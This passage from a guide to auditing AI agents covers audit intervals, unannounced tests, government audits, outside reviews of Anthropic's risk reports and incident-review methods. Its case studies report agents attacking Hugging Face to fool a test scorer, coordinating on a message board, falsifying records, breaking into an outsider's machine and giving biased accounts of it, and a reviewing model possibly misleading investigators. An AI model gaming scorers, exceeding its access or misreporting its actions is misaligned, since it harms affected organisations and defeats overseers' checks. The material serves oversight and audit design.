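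The scan missed a fourth case, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering records to share with METR, an outside reviewer. Even an audit meant to test every record can therefore miss cases if nobody thought to include some of the records.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A model read those and found the same four cases, but no others as serious. Random sampling could hardly have replaced this scan, because if each case was in one transcript, Anthropic would have had to sample more than half of the 481 million for a 95 percent chance of including any of them. Finding the four again is only mild evidence that the scan would catch other cases, since its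 designers already knew what those four looked like.

### How often to audit

Suppose audits come at a fixed interval *T* and a failure starts at a random moment between two of them. The next audit is then *T*/2 away on average. If each audit catches the failure with probability *p*, the company needs 1/*p* audits on average, and every audit after the first adds a full interval. The mean delay is therefore

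*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

If yearly audits catch every failure, the mean delay between a failure starting and being detected is six months. If each audit catches only half of the failures, it is 18 months. Auditing twice as often would cut this to nine months, while tests that miss nothing would cut it to six. A company with weak tests may therefore gain more from improving them than from auditing twice as often.

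More frequent audits cost more, and later detection loses more. Let *c* be the cost of one audit, *f* the number of failures a year, and *d* what one failure would lose if it ran for a whole year. With *T* in years, the yearly cost is

*c*/*T* + *f*·*d*·*T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

*T* = √( *c* / (*f*·*d*·(1/*p* − 1/2)) )

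Suppose an audit costs $20,000, two failures occur a year, and each failure costs the company $5,000 a day until an audit catches it. If every audit catches every failure, the cheapest interval between audits is 38 days. If each audit catches half of them, the cheapest interval is 22 days. When every failure is caught, auditing every 38 days costs about $191,000 a year, and failures cost about the same. Auditing once a year would cost $20,000, but failures would cost about $1.8 million.

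These results depend on several assumptions:

- Failures start evenly through the year. In practice many start just after a change.
- Each audit has the same chance of catching a failure, whatever the earlier ones missed. If the auditors repeat a test that can't detect a certain failure, they will miss it every time, so they need to vary their tests.
- The loss is the same every day. An agent that deletes a database does all its damage at once, and no audit interval helps with that.
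- Nothing else catches the failure first, and the company stops it on the day of the audit.

The least realistic assumption is usually that nothing else catches the failure. If monitoring quickly catches nine failures in ten, only 0.2 a year are left for the audit to find, and the best interval rises from 38 days to about 121. Auditors can therefore audit less often when monitoring is good, but they first have to confirm that it is.

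Rough guesses are enough for the other inputs. If the company's estimate of *f* is four times too high or too low, the interval is wrong by a factor of two, but the yearly cost is only 25 percent above the minimum.

The company can also apply the formula to each test separately. A script that compares the agent's live permissions with the permissions it was approved for might cost $10 a run, including the time someone spends on its results. With the same failures and losses, the best interval is about 20 hours, which justifies running it every night. An off-switch test takes several people an afternoon, so it can be done every few months. If the company bundles all the tests into a yearly audit, it will run the cheap ones far too rarely.

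### Early tests and unannounced tests

When an agent's model or permissions change, auditors should test it again earlier than scheduled, because failures cluster after changes and the old evidence no longer applies. If the auditors read 299 clean sessions in February and the supplier replaced the model in March, they have read no sessions from the agent now in use.

The early test can be small. After the purchasing agent gained its approval right in March, someone outside purchasing could have spent a morning trying to get a €12,000 order past the €5,000 limit, before any supplier tried. Small changes can also add up, so the company might order a full audit after, say, the fifth minor change.

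Auditors should run some tests without notice because people prepare for audits. A manager who approves every request in two seconds will read more carefully in audit week, and a team with a backlog of alerts will clear it the week before. If auditors always come in January, somebody could lower an agent's limit in December and restore it in February. Advance notice does less harm when the evidence already has reliable dates, as a tamper-evident change history does.

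Unpredictable audit dates slow detection somewhat. If evenly spaced quarterly audits catch every problem, the mean delay before detection is 1.5 months. Entirely random dates, averaging four audits a year, would double it to three months because some gaps between audits would be long. Picking one random day in each quarter raises the delay only to 1.75 months and still keeps the dates hard to predict.

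Tests that depend on people are the best ones to run unannounced. An auditor might trigger a harmless but serious-looking alert on a Sunday morning and time the response. At least two senior people should know about the drill and be able to call it off, so that staff don't report a breach to customers or shut down an important system. The agent also shouldn't be able to tell that it is being tested, so a test request should look like an ordinary one and arrive by the same route.

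### What government auditors found

Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside US federal agencies, have produced some of the few public audits of AI. In May 2026, the Agriculture Department's inspector general published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report on its inspection of the department's AI. According to ExecutiveGov, 73 of 82 uses of AI had no authorisation to operate, the formal decision that a system is secure enough to run. The department had also missed government deadlines for updating its AI policies and putting minimum safeguards on critical systems. Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn't have the required controls* (2026) adds that the department had no policy on generative AI, although it was already using AI to estimate crop yields and make recommendations on permits.

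The Department of Veterans Affairs had a similar problem in its hospitals, which gave clinical staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Copilot Chat. The department's inspector general examined the tools between October 2025 and February 2026 and made three recommendations in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*. FedScoop reports that weak governance created risks for patients and limited the department's ability to monitor errors. A pilot of a separate tool that drafts clinical notes seemed to have more governance.

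FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* describes a memo that the inspector general issued before the full report. The memo warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Company auditors can also report urgent findings before their full report is ready.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) examined the tax agency, the IRS, which had listed 126 active uses of AI nine months earlier, in June 2025. GAO found that the list was incomplete and that staff cuts had left too few skilled people to support or develop AI tools. An earlier GAO report, *Generative AI Use and Management*, covers the growth in generative AI use and the challenges that selected agencies reported themselves, so it is weaker evidence than a test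 of their controls.

Most of these findings are about missing policies, approvals and records, so they don't measure how often the tools gave harmful answers. But they suggest that a first audit of AI will often stop at the design stage, because there are few controls in operation for the auditors to test.

### The filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms its outside contractors used, though people had good reason to think the filters were working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, to April 2026. Anthropic had meant the setting that switched them off only for internal use. A test at launch would have found the gap, because it opened that day. The filters failed on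 every exchange through those platforms, so one test message that they should have blocked, sent from a contractor's account, would have been enough. The same test suits any company with a filter, and it should cover every route by which people or programs reach the model.

The Next Web doesn't report how Anthropic discovered the gap. In April 2026, an outsider's tip to Anthropic exposed a different failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained that failure within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

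Anthropic's periodic review had missed the gap. The company published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off for contractors, and later admitted that the report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. Anthropic also concluded that finding this gap makes it more likely that similar ones exist. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to any audit that takes its scope from a list of known risks.

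### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' wishes as low. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on this risk for METR in October and tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out such behaviour with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

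An auditor would call this a qualified opinion, and the qualification matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the next model may raise it even if every control stays the same.

The terms of the review were weak because Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. A veto can still bias the public record, because readers never see a review that a company has blocked.

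METR got better terms for a second review, which covered the section on models that automate research and development. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, concluding that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

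Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, check the draft of the August report against internal documents, messages and code. According to The Next Web, this took 24 minutes, and the model's review began by disclosing its conflict of interest. The review criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative. A company's own model can't count as an independent auditor, but its criticism is consistent with that of METR's reviewers, who had also seen the unredacted text.

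Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, may request an outside review of the reports. Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one for the August report and argues that it should next time.

### Duties to audit

ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits to show whether an organisation's system for managing AI meets the organisation's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether staff apply it in practice. The organisation must plan the frequency and methods of its audits, considering how important each process is and what earlier audits found. It must define the scope and criteria of each audit, report the results to the managers concerned, keep records as evidence and correct the problems that auditors find.

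The standard doesn't set an interval or a sample size, so an organisation can use the formulas above to choose them. An organisation that wants a certificate also needs an outside audit, followed by yearly surveillance audits and a full renewal every three years. In these audits, the auditors assess the management system and look at only some of the AI it covers, so a certified company could still have an agent like the purchasing one with a limit that nobody approved.

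Illinois has gone further for the largest AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, the law takes effect in January 2027, and its audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. That requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from its own internal use of its models, and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

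Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of such models. The report must cover material deviations and the company's internal controls, and explain the method and the information the auditor used. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

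| | METR, October 2026 | METR, November 2026 | Illinois audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One section of a risk report | Another section of the same report | Compliance with the law's requirements on risk frameworks |
| Access | Internal version of the report | Private version and extensive internal data | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted |
| Company's control over publication | Veto and redaction | Redaction, which METR may disclose | Redaction on listed grounds, which the company must describe and justify |

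The Illinois terms are the strongest of the three on publication, but the company writes the framework it is audited against, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework. The company may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, which is reasonable for security but slows the work. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have little settled practice to draw on for the safety of such models.

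The law doesn't apply to ordinary companies that only use AI, such as the invented one. Their duties depend more on what they use AI for and where. For example, since 2023 New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year.

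## Reviews started by an incident

An incident-driven review begins when someone knows or suspects that something has gone wrong. In the invented company, this happens on 15 June, when a supplier complains that a competitor keeps winning orders without a second quote. The reviewers then have to explain how the purchasing agent came to approve split orders for more than ten weeks.

### What starts a review

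The most obvious trigger for a review is harm, such as a payment to the wrong account. A complaint may also arrive before anyone inside has noticed harm, sometimes from an outsider with nothing at stake, like the academic who found the invented references in Deloitte's work. Staff can also report a near miss, a failure that luck or a person stopped in time, such as when an employee deletes an email with the salary list from an agent's outbox. Near misses are more common than accidents and often have the same causes, but people tend to report them only if they don't expect to be punished. An incident at another organisation can also prompt a review, as when Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure.

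The company can't review every incident in depth, so it should decide beforehand which ones get a full review. The list might include any loss over €5,000, any leak of personal data, any case where an agent got around a restriction, and any near miss that happens twice.

### Preserving the evidence

Repairs can destroy evidence, so the reviewers start by copying the agent's sessions, standing instructions and permissions, along with the purchasing system's records. They have to suspend automatic deletion, and they also record the exact model versions in use on 2 April and now.

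After the July outage, OpenAI preserved the storage of the server that agents had taken over, according to its technical report. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. That kept the model from doing more harm, but even OpenAI's researchers could no longer question it. Customers that rent a model can't preserve it, so they can only ask how long the version will stay available and run their tests before then.

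### The timeline and the causes

The head of purchasing raised the agent's limit, so someone else should lead the review. The timeline should show when each event happened and when someone first learned of it. The log should record a time for every action. METR's investigators had transcripts that gave times only for the start and end of each agent's run at OpenAI, so they had to estimate the times in between. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

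The last mistake on a timeline is rarely the only cause. As with an audit finding, the reviewers should look beyond the agent's limit and ask why purchasing could raise it without anyone noticing. They can stop when they reach a cause the company can change, so "the supplier was dishonest" isn't enough.

### Why repeating the task may mislead

Because an agent can act differently from run to run, the failure may not recur when reviewers repeat the task. If the agent makes a mistake in one run out of 20, there is about a 60 percent chance that it won't make that mistake in any of ten reruns. To test a suspected cause, reviewers need one batch of reruns with the cause present and another without it.

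The reruns also need the original set-up. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, so a reviewer who tested it that way might have concluded that it was safe. If the supplier has replaced the model, a rerun without the failure is encouraging evidence about the new model but doesn't explain the old failure.

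Questioning an agent about an incident is no substitute for reading its session record. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic questioned a model that had broken into a real organisation's machine during a test. In 79 percent of its answers the model called the machine a target built for the exercise, and in 21 percent a real machine that was part of the exercise. It never said that the machine belonged to an outsider, although the session record showed that it had briefly considered that possibility during the attack.

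### Searching for the same pattern, and checking the fixes

Once the reviewers understand the failure, they search past records for similar ones, and they should define the pattern broadly. For example, they should search for any orders that together exceed a limit, which covers every supplier and every agent that can spend money, because a search for three orders of €4,000 would find only one supplier. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own search had found a few accounts on other services that its models had entered with exposed credentials, some during other tests.

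Each fix then needs an owner, a deadline and a later retest by somebody who didn't make it, just as an audit finding does.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

At OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Their report of 26 August 2026 gives an unusually full account of what such a review takes:

| Resource | Amount |
|---|---|
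| People | Three investigators, who also questioned nine OpenAI researchers |
| Time | Six days on site in three visits, and four weeks from agreement to publication |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
| Computing | About $400,000 worth of model use, which OpenAI provided free |

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and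 the final set contained a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Any reviewer who receives records that somebody else selected could run the same check.

Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it on purpose, but judged that the work would have been impossible in the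 time without AI. A company in the same position should use a model from a different supplier than the agents under review, as it should for a monitor, and have a person read the sessions behind each main finding.

The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, and it didn't mention a message board. It first disclosed the board at a conference on 5 August, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, which they believed would also check how they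 had got the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Guarding the answers better would have left the agents' main reason for the attack in place. It would be better to fix the test, because its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

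About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, though METR saw only small, obvious trials. METR could not establish why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The attack faded after that, so it isn't clear whether anyone meant to stop it.

### Limits and doubts about independence

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation, and the investigators did almost all of their work from 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI responded. The investigators had no access to the main model, which powered about 95 percent of the agents, so they couldn't rerun anything with it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR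 states that OpenAI made no other redactions that were important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes them.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI gave the review such a narrow scope and only six days. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argues the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. METR took no payment, but it admits that, as with its *Frontier Risk Report*, its wish to keep companies cooperating affected some of its drafting choices.

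The findings seem fairly reliable, because many are unflattering to OpenAI and the company supplied more records when METR pointed out gaps. The greater weakness is that there were questions METR couldn't ask, so although readers learn in detail why the agents attacked, they have only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises an earlier, broader proposal from METR that AI companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Under the proposal, investigators would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. METR had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, which supports making these reviews routine.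 It concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests doing a quick, narrow one first.

Anthropic's later agreement with METR, on four incidents of its own, is closer to that proposal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week term, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission for employees to share confidential information.

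### Reporting deadlines

Some laws force a company to start a review, because it has to tell the authorities what happened by a fixed date.

| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Since January 2026 |
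| New York's RAISE Act | Such developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's supplier | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 |

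The American laws cover few incidents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the incidents listed in California's SB 53 include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The law also lists a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53, because it injured nobody and METR found that the agents mostly tried to fool a scorer and only rarely people.

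The reports can also be short. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, New York requires the date, why the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A company can report all of this without knowing the cause. The EU's rules for high-risk systems go further by requiring the supplier to investigate, and to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings.

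None of the American duties applies to the invented company. If it used a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, it would have to tell the supplier and the authorities about a serious incident immediately. It is more likely to face the 72-hour reporting deadline in the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies when an agent leaks personal data and the leak could put people at risk. The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the leak, so a weak monitor delays both the report and the response.

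### Built-in biases

Reviews study only the failures that somebody noticed, and the public sees fewer still. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI didn't disclose this until Reuters made it public. Studying only known failures can mislead reviewers about the causes. Suppose that in three of a company's four incidents, a manager had approved the agent's request within five seconds. Quick approval would look like a cause, even if it were just as common in harmless sessions. Reviewers should therefore check how often each suspected cause appears in a random sample of harmless sessions.

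Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical event. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than those who weren't, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But a reviewer who looks only at the alert of 27 June doesn't see the other alerts that staff had to sort. One remedy is to mix that alert with others from the same week and give them to a colleague who doesn't know the outcome. If the colleague also dismisses it, the company should improve the alert or the rule for handling it, because blaming the person on call won't help the next person who gets a similar alert.

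Fixes also tend to target the way the last incident happened. OpenAI blocked the flaw that agents had used in June, and the agents soon found another. The purchasing company could make the same mistake by checking each supplier's total orders over seven days, since a €4,000 order every eight days would still pass. Before closing a review, reviewers should ask somebody to find two other ways to cause the same loss, then test whether the fix stops those too.

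## Scheduled audits and incident reviews compared

An incident review can start only after somebody notices a failure. Suppose the invented company's agents have 20 failures a year. Six come to light after two months, because a supplier complains or a payment goes missing. Nobody complains about the other 14, so they continue however good the reviews of the six are.

Reviewers who search past records for the pattern behind an incident may find a few more failures like it, but they will miss silent failures that have a different cause.

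A scheduled audit doesn't depend on a complaint. If the company audits every quarter and each audit catches half of the failures still running, the interval formula gives a mean detection delay of 4.5 months.

| | Incident reviews only | Quarterly audits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mean delay for those found | 2 months | 4.5 months | about 3.7 months |

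The company with no audits has the shortest average detection delay in the table, but only because the average excludes its 14 silent failures. So a company that measures its detection delay from known incidents can look fast because it fails to detect many others.

The audit column favors audits because it assumes every failure is of a kind auditors can detect. The comparison also depends heavily on the share of failures that would become obvious without an audit. If 18 of the 20 would, quarterly audits would add little for their cost.

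### Delay, depth, cost and behaviour

| | Scheduled audit | Incident review |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Limited by the interval, if the test can detect the failure | Anything from minutes to never |
| Failures found | Weak or missing controls, including those that have harmed nobody yet | Failures that hurt someone who notices, including kinds nobody thought to test for |
| Depth | A little about many agents | A lot about one failure |
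| Cost | Known in advance, and mostly spent on work that is sound | Hard to predict, but nearly all spent on a real failure |
| Behaviour | Staff take care when they expect a test | Staff take care afterwards, but may hide the next failure if they fear blame |

Auditors who sample sessions at random spend most of their time on sound work. If one session in 1,000 breaks a rule and each takes five minutes to read, they need more than 80 hours, on average, to find each violation. An incident review starts from a known failure, so reviewers can spend their time explaining it in more depth than a routine audit would. For example, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident found a motive that OpenAI had missed in its first account.

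A scheduled audit is more useful than an incident review before any harm occurs, as in the weeks when the purchasing agent had its unapproved power and no supplier had yet used it.

There is little direct evidence comparing scheduled audits with incident reviews for AI. The closest is OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with staff reports, which favoured the monitor but did not include the number of reports. The best evidence comes from other fields, and whether each result applies to AI depends on how AI agents fail.

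### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about people who steal from or cheat the organisation they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
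|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or other monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

Tips exposed almost three times as many frauds as internal audit did. Just over half of the tips came from employees, and about a fifth came from customers.

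Internal audits were no faster than tips, at 12 months each. Continuous methods were the fastest, which supports frequent checks over both yearly audits and complaints. Monitoring accounts for few cases, although about half of the organisations had some form of proactive data monitoring. Part of the reason may be that each examiner reported their largest case, and frauds that monitoring stops early rarely grow that large.

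ACFE also found that frauds lasted a median of 8 months and cost $74,000 in organisations that ran surprise audits, against 16 months and $149,000 in those that didn't. In organisations with proactive data monitoring, the figures were 9 months and $70,000, against 16 months and $150,000 in those without it.

These are only correlations, because nobody assigned surprise audits at random, and organisations that run them probably take more care in general. All 18 controls that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses. Organisations with employee support programmes, which help staff with personal problems, had losses 36 percent lower, though their frauds lasted just as long. The programmes may prevent some thefts, but an explanation at least as likely is that organisations with one control tend to have many others. Organisation size explains less than one might expect. Only 16 percent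 of organisations with fewer than 100 employees ran surprise audits, compared with 52 percent of larger ones, but the smaller organisations' median loss was only slightly higher.

ACFE's claim about training has a similar problem. ACFE states that staff with fraud training were more than twice as likely to send in a useful tip, because 71 percent of the employees who did so had been trained. But 67 percent of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so trained staff would make up about two-thirds of the tipsters even if training had no effect.

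The 43 percent figure for tips would carry over to AI agents only if people near an agent noticed when it went wrong. Colleagues can often notice something odd about a thief, and 84 percent of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. An agent that works at night through its own account may have no colleagues to notice anything, in which case tips would have to come mostly from customers and suppliers, who see only the part of its work that reaches them. If surprise audits reduce losses by making people more careful, they would help with agents only by influencing the people who set the agents' permissions and handle their alerts.

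The survey also can't show how many frauds stay hidden, because it includes only solved cases.

Organisations also often learn about computer break-ins from others. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57 percent of the organisations whose break-ins it investigated in 2024 first heard of them from someone outside. The intruders had been inside for a median of 26 days when an outside body, such as the police, gave the warning, 10 days when the organisation found them itself, and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand.

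Mandiant's clients had problems serious enough to call in investigators, so the figures probably leave out many intrusions that staff stopped quickly. The 5-day group has no real counterpart among faulty agents, because their failures don't come with ransom notes. The gap between 10 and 26 days would also apply to agents if outsiders learn of a failure only after the damage has reached them, as Hugging Face did.

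### Hospital records and staff reports

The fraud survey covers only failures that somebody found. Hospital researchers have instead taken a random sample of patient records and checked how many failures each method caught. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of 795 adult patients admitted in October 2004 to three large American hospitals known for their work on patient safety.

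The researchers compared three methods. The first was a record review, in which nurses and pharmacists looked for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal test result, investigated each one, and passed their findings to a doctor. The second used automatic indicators that search the codes hospitals assign to diagnoses and treatment. The third was the hospitals' system for voluntary reports by staff.

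| Severity of harm | All harms found | Record review | Automatic indicators | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 360 | 328 | 30 | 2 |
| Permanent | 11 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 393 | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Staff reported 4 of the 393 harms, or 1 percent, and only 2 of the 33 that were permanent, needed life-saving treatment or ended in death. Even a hospital that investigated every report perfectly would have learned almost nothing about the unreported harms.

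The record review missed some harms too. The three columns add up exactly to the total, so each harm is counted under only one method. If that means no two methods found the same harm, the record review missed half of the harms that ended in death, and a simple search of codes found them. This is a good reason to run a few crude automatic checks alongside careful reading.

At one hospital, a separate team also read the sampled patients' complete files as a benchmark for the methods. The record review identified 95 percent of the harmed patients, while voluntary reports identified none. A broader set of automatic codes identified 47 percent but wrongly flagged about one in ten unharmed patients.

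Classen and colleagues had a stake in the result, since they all had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the review method and paid for part of the study. They also counted every harm from care, preventable or not, so not all 393 were mistakes. Even so, only a very large bias could explain a gap of 354 to 4.

The result applies to AI agents only if their failures leave signs that a trained reader recognises, as an antidote does in a patient's record. Drift from the task probably leaves such signs, but a plausible wrong answer doesn't. Staff would also have to report failures about as rarely as hospital staff did. They may do so even less often, because the employee who started an agent often isn't watching it, while a nurse is usually in the room.

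The failures would also have to be common for sampling to work well. Harm occurred in a third of the hospital admissions, so 795 records were plenty. If 2 percent of an agent's outputs are wrong, a sample of 795 would contain about 16 errors, which is still enough. But a sample of that size would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions, and complaints may well reveal it first.

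### Safety inspections by lottery

Finding more failures is useful only if it reduces later failures. The best evidence on whether it does comes from workplace safety. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. In a 2012 paper in Science, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected.

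In his testimony to a US congressional committee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) reported that inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections hurt sales, jobs or the firms' survival.

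The agency selected firms by lottery, but the researchers didn't know which firms were in the draw but not selected, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. For that reason the U.S. Department of Labor's review classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its evidence as moderate, although Levine calls it a randomised trial.

A larger study of a federal programme did include the firms that were not drawn for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes the trial, which the foundation supported and which covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Being chosen for inspection cut serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years, or 4 percent at the workplaces that inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p*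 = 0.07).

The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports an effect of 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The gap between the 9 percent and 3 percent figures may come partly from how the researchers treated workplaces that were not drawn for inspection but were inspected later anyway, as about a quarter were within three years. The 3 percent figure is more cautious because it comes from the analysis they had fixed in advance. Even at 3 percent, the inspections look worthwhile, because each cost the agency only about $3,400.

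These studies compared inspections with no inspections, not with accident reviews. The benefit would carry over to AI agents only if the people being audited had both the power and a reason to fix what the auditor finds. Federal safety inspectors can fine an employer, while an internal auditor can usually only report to the audit committee. The fixes would also have to last. A machine guard still works five years later, but a new model version can undo a fix to an agent's instructions within months.

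Levine's testimony also explains why reviews that follow an accident are hard to judge. Injuries usually fall after a spike, whether or not an inspector comes. Likewise, if an agent averages two complaints a month and gets six in June, July will probably be better even if the fix in between did nothing. To learn whether it worked, a company should compare the agent with similar agents that didn't get the fix, or wait for several months of data.

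Inspections can also increase the number of recorded problems by prompting better record-keeping. Levine reports that recorded injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the government fined a few plants heavily for poor record-keeping. His team therefore counted injuries from insurance claims, which inspections don't affect in the same way. A company should likewise expect more recorded failures after it audits its agents' logs. It would learn more about the real trend from refunds or cancelled orders.

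### When inspectors choose where to go

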